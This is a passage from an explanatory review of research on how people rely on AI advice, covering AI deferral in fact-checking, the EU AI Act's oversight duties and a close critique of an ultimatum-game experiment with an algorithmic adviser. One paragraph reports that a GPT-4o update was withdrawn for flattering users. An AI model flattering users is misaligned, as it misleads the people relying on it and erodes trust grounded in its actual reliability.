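A designer could also have the AI decide some cases, advise people on others, and leave the rest to people without advice. Agarwal and colleagues found no reason to hide the AI's estimate in any of the cases left to people, but showing it added only 0.2 percentage points to accuracy, which was not statistically significant. Nearly all the benefit came from choosing whether the AI or a person should decide each case. Combining people's own assessments with the AI's by formula would have raised accuracy only to about 75.3%.

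The policy has drawbacks that don't show up in overall accuracy. The AI counts as "confident" whenever it is more reliable alone than people are with its help. At an estimate of 69%, its verdict is wrong 31% of the time, and no person sees the statement. People who handle only doubtful cases may also lose the practice they need to judge them. The policy depends on well-calibrated probabilities too, which a developer can produce only with many cases whose answers are known.

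People have less to add when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, and internet access, the best policy would leave 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. The AI alone would be right 86.4% of the time, compared with 86.7% under the best policy and 83.0% for people given advice on every statement. The last two figures are predictions that assume people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

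### What developers ask of their assistants

A company can design a fact-checking tool for one task, but a chatbot developer has to set rules for every kind of question, including questions from people who consult the chatbot every day. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that, besides following too many wrong answers, people may come to use AI more often than they need to, in place of their own judgment, and lose the skills they would need to check it.

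In the constitution it published for its assistant Claude in January 2026, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said they want to learn should get help learning. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid flattery, and wants people's trust in AI to depend on whether the AI deserves it. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI also asks them not to flatter users and to express uncertainty, especially when the stakes are high. In October 2025 it added guidance against encouraging emotional reliance on the assistant.

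These are statements of what the companies want, but a model may behave differently. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much, although flattery was already against the Model Spec. The company acknowledged that it had not tested specifically for flattery before release. Training can also work against the rules. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which the people who rate models' answers often preferred confident ones, whether or not they were correct.

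A developer could test whether users rely on the assistant more wisely by randomly assigning people a version trained to follow the rules or one without that training, and comparing how often each group accepts right and wrong answers. Checking only whether replies contain hedges or suggest other sources of help would not show this.

### Informed overseers under the EU AI Act

European law relies heavily on people to understand and oversee AI systems. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks. Under this article, the bank must be able to make sense of its loan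 program's scores, but a clerk need not receive a full explanation of every decision.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

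The EU postponed these duties in 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Knowing about automation bias may prevent only some of the errors it causes. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught some participants about the bias and the resulting errors. These participants followed fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid, but they missed just as many events that the aid had failed to report. Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error. A warning may remind people to question a system's instructions, but it doesn't show them where to look for problems the system hasn't reported.

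Understanding a system's limits is not enough to prevent overreliance. Most students in a study by Jones and colleagues followed an assistant they knew was often wrong, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

Overseers can also introduce errors. Agarwal and colleagues' participants met many of the conditions in Article 14. They had learned what the AI's estimates meant, had answered questions to check their understanding, and could overrule any estimate. They were no more accurate than the AI alone, mainly because they overruled it when it was right. Article 14 covers the risk of relying on a system too much but not the risk of relying on it too little, and a warning about automation bias might have made these participants less accurate.

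Overseers are useful for more than accuracy, because someone has to answer to a refused applicant, and a person may notice that a system has failed in a way its developers never tested for. But a deployer that relies on overseers to catch ordinary errors should check that they do. It could mix cases with known answers into their normal work, then count how many wrong outputs they correct and how many correct ones they overturn.

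## A bargaining experiment with an explained adviser

In the experiments described so far, the advice affected only the person who received it. A scan shows the same shadows whether or not a program marks them for the radiologist. But in a negotiation, the other side may change its behaviour when it learns that its opponent has an adviser, which may make advice based on past behaviour less accurate.

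Erlei, Awounang Nekdem and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Algorithmic Decision Making on Human Behavior*, studied both sides of a negotiation with 1,178 people recruited online. Some made offers using an adviser, with or without an explanation of how it worked. Others received offers and learned that the person making the offer had an adviser. The experiment grew out of a plan Anand and colleagues published two years earlier.

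### The ultimatum game

Both versions use the ultimatum game, which economists have studied since 1982. One player, the proposer, gets a sum of money and offers part of it to a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if the responder rejects, both get nothing.

If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept a single cent, since a cent is better than nothing, and a proposer who expected this would offer no more. People rarely play this way. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and that responders rejected 16% of offers. According to *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* (2018), responders reject more than half of offers between 10 and 20% of the money.

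A responder who rejects 20 cents out of a dollar gives up 20 cents to deprive the proposer of 80. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) describes two main explanations for this. One is that responders care about what the other player gets, because they want to punish bad behaviour or dislike unequal outcomes, so rejecting the offer achieves something they want. The other is that a low offer makes them angry, and the anger overrides their interests. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* (2024) notes that responders reject far fewer low offers when they think they are playing against a computer, so they seem to object to how a person treats them and not just to getting a small share.

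Whatever the responder's motives, the proposer's problem is to guess the smallest offer that the responder will accept, known as the minimum acceptable offer. The proposer's expected income is

(sum of money − offer) × chance that the responder accepts

A higher offer leaves the proposer less of the money but is more likely to be accepted. The proposer knows exactly how much they would keep but has to guess the chance of acceptance, which an adviser with data on earlier games can estimate.

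Erlei and colleagues' participants bargained over only $1, but the small stake probably had little effect on their offers. In an earlier version of their paper, Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that going from the smallest sum in their data to the largest, relative to national income per person, lowers the share offered by less than six percentage points. Responders reject fewer offers when more money is at stake, so the experiment may exaggerate how often large deals would fail. In *Economic Games on the Internet*, Amir, Rand and Gal (2012) recruited players from Amazon Mechanical Turk, the online labour market that Erlei and colleagues also used, and found that offers and minimum acceptable offers were similar whether people played for up to $1 or for nothing. Offers averaged 48.1% and minimums 33.7%, both within the range of earlier studies that used the same method.

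### An adviser that favoured an even split

Erlei and colleagues first had 103 proposers and 103 responders play without an adviser. Before seeing an offer, each responder named the minimum they would accept. This gives better training data than a yes or no, because a responder who accepts 50 cents might also have accepted 30, while a stated minimum of 45 shows exactly which offers would succeed. The average minimum was 40.1 cents.

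The adviser learned only from the distribution of these minimums. It had no information about the individual responder, so it gave the same advice for everyone. It calculated how likely a responder was to accept each possible offer and recommended the one that would have earned proposers the most on average, which was 50 cents. According to the accuracy information that some participants received, responders would accept 95% of offers that followed the advice, so a proposer who offered 50 cents could expect to earn 0.95 × 50, or 47.5 cents. An offer of 40 cents would earn as much only if responders accepted it more than 79% of the time.

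Proposers made an offer before they knew that an adviser existed. They then learned about it, could consult it as often as they liked, and made a final offer. They consulted it by entering a possible offer. The adviser returned the probability that the responder would accept that offer and the probability that it was the best offer, meaning that it exactly matched the minimum the responder would accept. The adviser did not show the best offer directly, so proposers had to work it out by trying different amounts.

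Three groups of proposers also read an explanation that the system had used 100 earlier games and "learned a fixed optimal offer, by testing each possible offer on prior bargaining situations". They read that this offer had given proposers the highest average gain, and that the system used the same process to judge other offers. This global explanation of the adviser's process did not mention the 50 cents or why responders reject low offers.

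One of these three groups also read about the adviser's accuracy. Besides the 95% figure, they learned that proposers who followed the advice could "gain 80% of the pie left by responders". This seems to mean 80% of the most that responders would have let them keep. An average minimum of 40 cents leaves about 60 cents for the proposer, and 47.5 is roughly 80% of 60. A participant who did not work this out might have thought that proposers would lose a fifth of the available money because of the adviser's mistakes.

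Erlei and colleagues also varied what proposers knew about the responders. One group without an explanation learned that the responder did not know about the adviser, and one group with an explanation learned that the responder did know. The other three groups were not told whether the responder knew.

Separate groups of responders took part in the disclosure treatments. They named a minimum, learned that the proposer could use an adviser, and could then change their minimum. Half also read the explanation that the proposers had read.

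### What the unexplained adviser achieved

The table shows the results for proposers, with offers and changes in cents. The average change ignores direction, so raising an offer from 40 to 50 and lowering one from 60 to 50 both count as a change of 10.

| What proposers had | First offer | Final offer | Average change | Queries | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser only | 41.5 | 45.7 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 0.54 |
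| Adviser; responder does not know | 44.7 | 49.4 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| Adviser and explanation | 47.0 | 48.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.61 |
| Adviser and explanation; responder knows | 46.7 | 49.3 | 8.3 | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| Adviser, explanation and accuracy | 44.6 | 46.5 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 0.66 |

About 90% of the proposers in every group consulted the adviser at least once. In the first group, responders would have rejected 33 of the 105 first offers (31%) but rejected 24 of the final ones (23%), a statistically significant drop.

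Both sides gained from the nine extra deals. Proposers earned 2.8 cents more on average and responders 5.8 cents more. Responders gained more because proposers who raised their offers also gave away money in games where the lower offer would have succeeded.

If every proposer in this group had offered 50 cents, only 6% of the deals would have failed. Erlei and colleagues therefore conclude that proposers gave the adviser too little weight, which is right if the proposers wanted to earn as much as possible on average. But they acknowledge that a proposer who offered 30 cents may have understood the advice and gambled on meeting an undemanding responder. They also report that some people used the adviser and switched from a good offer to a bad one.

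Learning that the responder didn't know about the adviser made no significant difference. Proposers in the first group may have assumed this anyway, or they may not have cared.

The experiment had no group that made two offers without advice. People may change an offer just because they get a second chance, and some may take the invitation to revise as a hint that their first offer was wrong. Average offers moved toward 50 cents in all five groups, as they would with an effective adviser, but part of that movement could have happened without one.

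### Whether explaining the adviser lowered trust

Proposers who read only the explanation, with no accuracy information or news about the responder, consulted the adviser more than those without an explanation (2.6 queries on average, compared with 2.0) but changed their offers less (by 2.5 cents, compared with 5.6). Both differences were statistically significant. Erlei and colleagues conclude that interpretability increased use of the adviser but reduced trust in it, and that proposers missed out on substantial gains as a result.

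The smaller change is weak evidence of lower trust, because the explained group had less reason to change their offers. Their first offers averaged 47.0 cents, compared with 41.5 in the unexplained group. Neither group had seen the adviser or the explanation at that stage, so the explanation cannot have caused this difference. Someone who already offers 50 cents will not change their offer if the adviser recommends the same amount, however much they trust it.

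Offers above and below 50 cents can cancel out in an average, but the spread of the first offers also indicates that the explained group started closer to 50 cents. Its first offers were typically about 14 cents away, compared with 18 to 20 cents in the other four groups, as calculated from the reported means and standard deviations. If the explained group had closed the same proportion of this distance as the unexplained group, it would have changed its offers by about 4.6 cents instead of 2.5. Starting closer to 50 cents therefore accounts for some of the difference from the unexplained group's change of 5.6 cents, and the rest is small enough to be due to chance.

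The weight of advice accounts for people's starting points by measuring how far they moved as a share of the distance to the advice. It was 0.61 with the explanation and 0.54 without, but the difference was not significant (p = .65). The comparison is imprecise because the measure excludes everyone who started at 50 cents, leaving only 81 of the 208 people in the two groups.

There is also a problem with the formula. Erlei and colleagues' paper gives the weight of advice as

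(final offer − advised offer) / (advised offer − first offer)

while the standard formula has the final offer minus the *first* offer on top. Suppose a proposer first offers 40 cents and ends at 45, halfway to the advised 50. The standard formula gives 5/10, or 0.5, but the printed one gives −5/10, or −0.5. The printed result is always exactly 1 lower, so someone who ignores the advice would score −1 and someone who follows it completely would score 0. To average 0.54 on that scale, people would have had to go well past the advice. The researchers probably used the standard formula and misprinted it, and the comparison between groups would be the same under either version.

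Erlei and colleagues preferred the average change because the adviser gave information on many offers instead of a single recommendation. A proposer might learn that a low offer is less risky than she had feared and reduce her offer. Under the weight of advice, this would count as rejecting the advice, although the adviser influenced her. That is a sensible reason to report the average change, but the average change does not measure trust. Using it that way would mean counting a move away from 50 cents as trust and a well-founded decision to stay at 50 as distrust. Both measures record behaviour, and the researchers did not ask proposers how much they trusted the adviser.

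The other two explained groups fit the paper's interpretation poorly. Proposers who received accuracy information as well as the explanation changed their offers by 5.6 cents, the same as those with no explanation. Those who knew that the responder knew about the adviser changed theirs by 8.3 cents. If explanations made people less willing to follow the advice, the group with the most information should show some sign of it. However, that group started farther from 50 cents than any other, which gave it more room to increase its offers, and its final offers were still lower than those of the other explained groups. Explanations may therefore still have had a slight negative effect.

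It is also unclear whether the explanation cost anyone money. Responders rejected 19% of the explained group's final offers, compared with 23% of the unexplained group's. This does not show that the explanation helped, because the explained group had made better offers from the start. But its average initial offer was only 3 cents below the advice, so the group cannot have lost much by staying close to it. If all its members had offered 50 cents, responders would have rejected about 9% of the offers, so the group missed some gains, as the unexplained group did.

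The increase in queries is better supported, though it appeared in only two of the three explained groups. The group that knew about the responder's knowledge made 2.0 queries on average, the same as the group without an explanation. The explanation may have increased queries by revealing that there was a single best offer, which gave people something to search for. More queries do not necessarily mean more reliance, and in this experiment they did not lead to larger changes.

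The explanation did not make people feel that they understood the adviser better. In the explained group, 75% agreed that they could understand why the system predicted that a responder would accept an offer, compared with 72% and 70% in the two groups without an explanation. The 72% comes from only 50 people, who answered after playing again in a follow-up. The adviser showed a probability for each offer, which most people may have found easy enough to follow without an explanation. Erlei and colleagues accept that an explanation that increased people's feeling of understanding could have a different effect.

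The description of the process also gave proposers no way to check the advice, because they could not look at the earlier games or learn anything about the responder. A chart of the minimums that earlier responders had named would have shown them how many people refuse 40 cents. The experiment did not include such a chart, which would have been closer to the explanations that help people in other tasks.

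### When the proposer knows that the responder knows

Proposers who learned that the responder knew about the adviser changed their offers the most, by an average of 8.3 cents, compared with 2.5 cents for proposers who read the same explanation but did not learn this. Erlei and colleagues infer that proposers give algorithmic advice more weight when they know that the responder is aware of the adviser.

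The evidence for an effect depends heavily on the baseline, and this comparison again uses the one group that hardly changed its offers. Compared with the first group, which had only the adviser and changed its offers by 5.6 cents, the increase to 8.3 cents could easily be chance. The difference in weight of advice between the two explained groups (0.81 and 0.61) was not significant either. The news may still have made proposers more careful to offer an even split, because they expected an informed responder to resent anything less.

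Proposers' predictions of their own behavior are inconclusive. Of those who knew the responder was uninformed, 30% agreed that they would have made a different offer to an informed one. Of those who knew the responder was informed, 17% agreed that they would have made a different offer to an uninformed one. Most people in both groups disagreed.

The more important result in this treatment is about the quality of the advice. Erlei and colleagues matched these proposers with responders who had learned about the adviser. If every proposer had offered 50 cents, 18% of deals would have failed, compared with 6% in the groups whose responders did not know about the adviser. A 50-cent offer would therefore have earned the proposer about 41 cents on average instead of 47.

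The adviser had learned from responders who thought they were facing an unaided person, but some informed responders wanted more than half. The two groups were different people, so the informed group may have included more who would have demanded over 50 cents anyway, though a difference of 12 percentage points is larger than chance alone would usually produce. Anand and colleagues had anticipated the general problem and planned to train a second adviser on games in which proposers already had an adviser and responders knew it. That second adviser might have recommended a higher offer or given a lower chance of success for an even split, but the 2020 experiment did not include it.

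### How responders reacted to disclosure

Each of the two disclosure groups had 105 responders. The table shows how their minimums changed once they learned that the proposer could use an adviser.

| | Disclosure only | Disclosure and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average minimum before disclosure | 41.4 cents | 38.9 cents |
| Average minimum after disclosure | 43.8 cents | 41.1 cents |
| Net increase | 2.4 cents | 2.2 cents |
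| Average change, up or down | 10.2 cents | 4.2 cents |
| Called the adviser unfair | 34% | 25% |
| Offers rejected, before and after | 23%, 28% | 20%, 25% |

Of the 105 responders who learned only that the adviser existed, 36 (34%) agreed that it was unfair for the proposer to have one. These 36 raised their minimums by 7.8 cents on average, or about 281 cents in total, slightly more than the net increase of about 255 cents across all 105. They made up 62% of the responders who revised their minimums, so at most about 22 of the other 69 changed theirs, and those changes roughly cancelled out.

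Erlei and colleagues conclude that feelings of unfairness seem to drive the higher demands. The pattern fits this explanation, but the responders gave their opinion about fairness after they had set their final minimum. Some may have called the adviser unfair to justify having asked for more money. People who are quick to feel cheated might also complain more and demand more, without the first causing the second.

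The increase of 7.8 cents is also less certain than it appears. The paper reports it as significant at p = .049, but the accompanying test statistic gives that value only for a one-sided test, which tests for an increase but not a decrease. A two-sided test gives about .10. A one-sided test can be reasonable if researchers predicted the direction, but the paper seems to use a two-sided test for the equivalent increase in the explained group (3.3 cents, p = .26).

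Responders could not gain by raising their minimum in this game, because the proposer never saw it and could not respond with a better offer. A higher minimum either made no difference or made a deal fail. In each disclosure group, five more deals out of 105 failed because of the revised minimums. Responders lost 1.8 cents on average without the explanation and 2.8 cents with it, and proposers lost money too. In an ordinary negotiation, people can announce their demands and may get a better offer by demanding more, so the experiment cannot show whether disclosure would leave them worse off there.

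Neither increase in rejections was statistically significant (p = .20 without the explanation and p = .06 with it). Five deals in each group are too few to estimate the harm from disclosure precisely.

### Fewer complaints and similar demands

Responders who read the explanation changed their minimums by an average of 4.2 cents, compared with 10.2 cents for those who didn't, and this difference was clearly significant. The average minimum still rose by about the same amount in both groups, because the explanation went along with fewer or smaller changes in both directions. The averages imply that, spread over everyone, increases came to 6.3 cents per person without the explanation and 3.2 with it, while decreases came to 3.9 cents and 1.0. More or larger decreases in the explained group would have saved some deals.

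The net increase was significant in the explained group (p = .02). Erlei and colleagues report no such test for the other group and describe its increase only as small. So the best direct evidence that responders demand more after disclosure comes from people who had received an explanation.

Fewer people called the adviser unfair when they were given the explanation, 26 out of 105 compared with 36 without it. Erlei and colleagues report that the explanation reduced perceptions of unfairness. However, a standard test comparing the two proportions gives a z of about 1.5 and a p of about .13, so a gap of this size could well arise by chance. Average agreement that the adviser was unfair, on a seven-point scale, was 3.5 without the explanation and 3.1 with it, which is also not a significant difference. An effect of this size would matter if it were real, but the experiment was too small to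 establish it.

Even if the explanation made the adviser seem fairer, it did not lower demands. The 26 people who still called the adviser unfair raised their minimums by 3.3 cents on average, which made up only about 86 of the group's total increase of 230 cents. The rest came from people who did not call it unfair, who raised their minimums by about 1.8 cents each. Without the explanation, people who did not call the adviser unfair lowered their minimums slightly on average. These differences are small and may be noise, but they count against the idea that disclosure raises demands only by making people feel unfairly treated.

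As with the proposers, no group of responders named a minimum twice without a disclosure in between. People with no fixed idea of what they would accept may give a different number the second time at random, which would add to the average size of the change in both disclosure groups. This is less likely to explain an average increase, since random changes should mostly cancel out, though being asked again might suggest to people that they had asked for too little. Comparing groups gives no firmer result. After disclosure, responders without an explanation wanted 43.8 cents, compared with 40.1 in the original games without an adviser, and this difference could also be due to chance.

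The paper describes randomly assigning people to be proposers or responders, but doesn't mention randomly assigning them to treatments. If the researchers ran the treatments on different days, the groups may have differed in ways that had nothing to do with the adviser. Groups could differ considerably even before the treatments began, since the first offers of proposers who later got the explained adviser and those who got the unexplained one were more than 5 cents apart.

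By the best estimate, disclosure raised responders' demands by about 2 cents and made a few more deals fail. It also seems to have reduced the adviser's benefit. When responders did not know about the adviser, they would have rejected 30 to 31% of proposers' first offers, and they rejected 19 to 23% of final offers. When both sides knew, responders rejected 26% of final offers, even though those offers averaged 49.3 cents. Erlei and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose algorithms could therefore have unintended consequences. Their concern is fair, but the case for such a duty does not depend only on how many deals succeed.

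Explanation had a different effect from disclosure. It led most proposers who received it to consult the adviser more, without clearly changing how much they relied on it. It also led responders to revise their minimums less, and may have made fewer of them call the adviser unfair. However, it did not reduce the average increase in demands or the number of extra failed deals. These results may depend on the explanation's content. Responders read that the system had chosen the offer with the highest average gain for proposers, which could make it sound like a tool for taking advantage of them, but they did not learn that this offer was an even split.

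## Why an adviser may change what negotiators count as fair

Responders in Erlei and colleagues' bargaining experiment raised their minimum demands by about 2 cents on average after learning that the proposer had an adviser. In a survey, 39% of those without an explanation and 30% of those with one agreed that they would have named a different minimum if the proposer had had no adviser, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

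Erlei and colleagues suggest several reasons. Responders may have felt unfairly treated. They may also judge offers by a different standard when an adviser is available, or be harder to convince that an offer is fair if a machine helped produce it. If either of the last two explanations is right, advisers can change what people count as a fair deal.

### What a social norm is

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow as long as they expect others to follow it and believe others think they should. Someone who joins the back of a queue would rather be at the front, but she sees other people waiting and knows they would object if she pushed in. If nobody else queued, she would have no reason to. A person may act on a moral conviction, by contrast, whatever others do or think.

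Ultimatum game players seem to learn something like a norm. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) describes an experiment in which people played repeatedly with changing partners and quickly came to offer and demand equal shares. It also cites a review of such repeated games, which found that responders accepted fewer low offers as they gained experience. If they had rejected low offers only because they misunderstood the game, they should have accepted more of them with experience.

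A norm depends on what people expect others to do or approve of, so an adviser could change it by changing only those expectations, without changing anyone's values. But a change in behaviour doesn't always mean the norm has changed. A proposer who raises her offer from 40 to 50 cents because she was advised that 40 is risky may still think 40 is fair.

### Four ways an adviser could shift the norm

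Responders may see a proposer's algorithmic adviser as an unfair advantage. A responder might accept 40 cents from someone who knows as little as she does, but want more from someone with an adviser. An explanation could reduce her resentment if it shows how little information the adviser has about her, or increase it if it shows that the adviser works well and helps only proposers.

If both sides had the same adviser, with the same explanation, neither could complain that the other had a tool they lacked. The adviser might still help proposers more, because estimates of which offers responders accept are mainly useful to them.

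Advice can also make an offer look calculated instead of kind. An offer of 45 cents seems generous from someone who wants to share, but less so from someone who has looked up the smallest amount that people usually accept. Explaining how the adviser works would often make this worse, because the explanation would describe the calculation, as Erlei and colleagues' explanation did. An explanation might help if it showed that the proposer had offered more than the adviser recommended. Giving the responder the same adviser would not make a calculated offer kinder, and would let her check how closely the offer matched the recommendation.

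The adviser may change what share each side seems to deserve. A proposer who offers 35 cents without advice may simply have misjudged what people accept, but the same offer may look greedy if the proposer has seen the chance of acceptance. Responders would understand this if the explanation covered what the adviser shows proposers, though an explanation that revealed large errors in the adviser's estimates would make a low offer somewhat more excusable. If both sides had the same adviser, responders would have less of an excuse too, since someone who demanded 60 cents would know that most people settle for less.

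Finally, an adviser could lead people to expect the same split. If everyone learns that it recommends 50 cents, people may expect 50 cents and think others will disapprove of anything lower. An explanation contributes to this only if it reveals the recommended split, and the explanation in Erlei and colleagues' experiment did not.

If both negotiators use the same adviser, each knows that the other has seen the same recommendation, which should strengthen their common expectation. They might then reach a deal more often. But an adviser trained on deals in which sellers kept 60% of the gains could make that uneven split seem normal to buyers too.

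### The same advice for everyone

A market experiment gives some evidence on whether people settle on a shared recommendation. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) put 129 people in groups of three. Each person ran an imaginary firm and chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds. The more the three firms produced in total, the lower the price they all received. Some groups received no advice, some received a separate recommendation for each participant, and some received a single recommendation that all three knew they shared.

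Over the 25 rounds, participants' choices moved closer to private recommendations but not meaningfully closer to shared ones. If a shared recommendation worked as a common expectation, people should have followed it more closely than a private one.

This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the private advice was also better. It told each firm the most profitable response to what the other two had just produced, while the shared advice averaged the best responses of all three. Both kinds of advice also changed every round, and a fixed recommendation, such as an even split, would be easier to adopt as a standard.

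In other groups, the researchers deliberately made the private recommendations too low. Low production raises prices, which benefits the three firms at their customers' expense. Participants did not know about this bias. By the last round, they were producing about 6 units less than people without advice and about 3 units less than people with unbiased private advice. They also earned more than people without advice. The competitive equilibrium, at which no firm could earn more by changing its output alone, was 24.75 units per firm.

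Biased advice can therefore change how a whole group behaves without the members agreeing on anything. The experiment does not show whether they came to regard low production as appropriate or just followed profitable advice. In either case, giving every negotiator the same kind of adviser risks a result that suits the negotiators and harms people outside the negotiation.

### Could dislike of unequal outcomes explain the demands?

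A simpler account does without norms. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, propose that people care about their own money but also dislike inequality. For someone who gets less than the other person, their formula is

value of the deal = own share − α × (other person's share − own share)

where α measures how much the person dislikes being behind. A rejected offer has a value of zero. A responder offered a share *s* of the money therefore accepts if *s* − α(1 − 2*s*) is at least zero, which means that

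*s* ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

With an α of 0, the responder accepts anything. With an α of 1, she wants at least a third.

Before disclosure, the average demand among responders who received no explanation was 41.4%, which implies an α of about 2.4. After disclosure, it was 43.8%, which implies an α of about 3.5. Their dislike of being behind, which α measures, would have to grow by almost half to explain an increase of about 2 cents.

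These figures are only illustrative, because the average α can't be calculated from the average demand. A person's α rises very steeply as their demand approaches 50 cents. For example, demands of 30 and 49 cents imply α values of 0.75 and 24.5, which average 12.6, but the average demand of 39.5 cents implies an α of only 1.9.

The main difficulty for this account, whatever the exact values, is that an adviser doesn't change what each player gets from a given offer. If a responder accepts 42 cents, the proposer keeps 58 cents with or without an adviser, so there is no reason for α to change. If disclosure really did raise demands, something other than the outcome must matter. The formula also can't explain why some informed responders would have rejected an even split, because α / (1 + 2α) is below one half however large α is.

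A defender of the theory could reply that responders count the adviser as part of what the proposer gets. If α stayed at 2.4 and a responder treated the adviser as worth about 6 cents to the proposer, her minimum would rise from 41.4 to 43.8 cents. But the split already includes any money the adviser helps the proposer earn, so this would count the benefit twice. A responder who reasons this way is objecting to the proposer's unequal advantage.

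Responders wanted about 40 cents before they had heard of an adviser, so dislike of inequality may still explain most of what they demand, but it doesn't explain the increase, if the increase is real.

### Machines as opponents

Other experiments on machines and fairness mostly study machines as delegates or opponents. A delegate, unlike an adviser, decides on a person's behalf. An opponent negotiates from the other side, and a machine in that role may play for a person or for nobody. These roles differ in who chooses the offer and who gets the money, and both can affect what seems fair.

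People may give up money to avoid a machine opponent. *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 480 participants in which responders could choose to bargain with a person, a person with an AI decision aid, or an autonomous AI system acting for a person who did nothing. Most chose a human opponent, and they demanded more to accept a deal with the autonomous system.

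The researchers also paid participants for accurately predicting how their opponents would behave. Most responders who expected to earn more from a human chose a human, as self-interest would suggest. But those who expected to earn the most from the autonomous system also overwhelmingly avoided that system.

The AI's earnings went to a person, so these responders were not simply refusing to give money to a machine. They may have believed, perhaps as a norm, that people should make their own offers. Or they may just have disliked dealing with algorithms, as people sometimes do when they reject algorithmic advice. In either case, they were avoiding a system that had replaced the human proposer. A proposer with an adviser still chooses the offer, so people may object to advice much less.

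Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found much less resistance to machines. They compared human opponents with algorithms that imitated human behaviour, algorithms that maximised their own gains, and algorithms that came with no explanation. In general, participants treated humans and algorithms alike, regardless of the type of algorithm or whether it was explained. But they were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

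Both results can be right, because choosing an opponent is different from bargaining with one. Someone may walk past a self-service till to reach a human cashier but pay the same price at either. Responders in the 2022 experiment could avoid the machine, and their choices may have revealed a dislike of it that would barely affect which offers they accept.

Ozkes and colleagues' result is evidence against a large effect of explaining that an offer is calculated. If calculation itself offended people, they should have reacted worse to an algorithm that openly maximised its gains than to one that imitated humans. A small effect is much harder to rule out. The minimums in Erlei and colleagues' original games had a standard deviation of about 19 cents. With that much variation, an experiment comparing two separate groups would need nearly 1,000 responders in each to have an 80% chance of detecting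 a difference of 2.4 cents.

Experiments with language models suggest that people are less generous to machines, at least when making offers. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) cites a study by Dvorak and colleagues (2025) in which proposers in the ultimatum game offered less when a language model decided for the responder. Proposers may have felt that fairness mattered less. They may also have expected the model to accept low offers, which is a prediction about the model rather than a view about what is fair.

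Fu and colleagues ran an experiment with 78 people at a Japanese university. Two players had up to three stages to agree on how to divide 100 points. If one player rejected an offer, the other made the next one, but delay reduced what both could earn. A third of the participants bargained with each other, and the rest bargained with GPT-5.4. Half of those who faced the model had a 50% chance of being paid based on what an AI player had earned against someone else. The points they left to the AI could therefore go to another participant, although the instructions did not state this explicitly.

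| Opponent | Average opening offer by people | Even splits, out of 130 opening offers | Share of opening offers below 50 that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 27 | 85.3% |
| AI | 38.2 | 9 | 86.0% |
| AI whose earnings might go to a person | 38.3 | 11 | 97.6% |

People offered less to the AI whether or not another person might receive its earnings. They were no more likely to reject low offers from the AI than from a human, and were much more willing to accept them if the AI's earnings might go to someone else. In that case, rejecting the offer would have punished a participant who had not made it.

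The difference in acceptance is large, but it comes from only 26 people in each group, who each responded to about five opening offers. The simplest test overstates the certainty because it treats all their decisions as independent, when the same person tends to make similar decisions. The AI also opened with 40 points almost every time, while human offers varied, so the first two acceptance rates are not based on identical offers.

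If people care about fairness mainly when a person gets the money, they should apply their usual standards to a proposer with an adviser, because the proposer keeps everything the advice helps them earn. Therefore, people making lower offers to a machine doesn't imply that they will make lower offers to a person who uses a machine for advice.

### Acting through a delegate

People may be fairer when a machine acts for them. *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) describes research by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) in which people programmed an agent to act for them in several tasks, including negotiation. The agents treated others more fairly than people acting for themselves did. One explanation is that people who give instructions in advance think about fairness in general instead of reacting on impulse.

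An adviser would not necessarily have this effect, because its user still makes the final offer in the moment. The responders in Erlei and colleagues' study were more like people instructing a delegate, since they had to name a minimum before they saw an offer. This may have led them to think more about what they considered fair than if they had been responding to an actual offer of 40 cents.

Mell and colleagues found that delegation can also lower people's standards. In their first study, some participants said which negotiating tactics they would use themselves, and others chose tactics for an agent that would negotiate for them. Those choosing for an agent were more willing to endorse deception, especially if they had little negotiating experience.

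In a later study, participants programmed an agent to negotiate for real money, then practised against another agent and could change their instructions. Those who had faced a tough negotiator became much more willing to have their own agent lie and manipulate emotions.

These findings make it doubtful that acting through a machine generally makes people more ethical. They also suggest that a single negotiation can change which tactics people find acceptable. They do not directly contradict de Melo and colleagues' results, because someone may want an even split and still be willing to bluff to get it.

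### An adviser that gave its reasons

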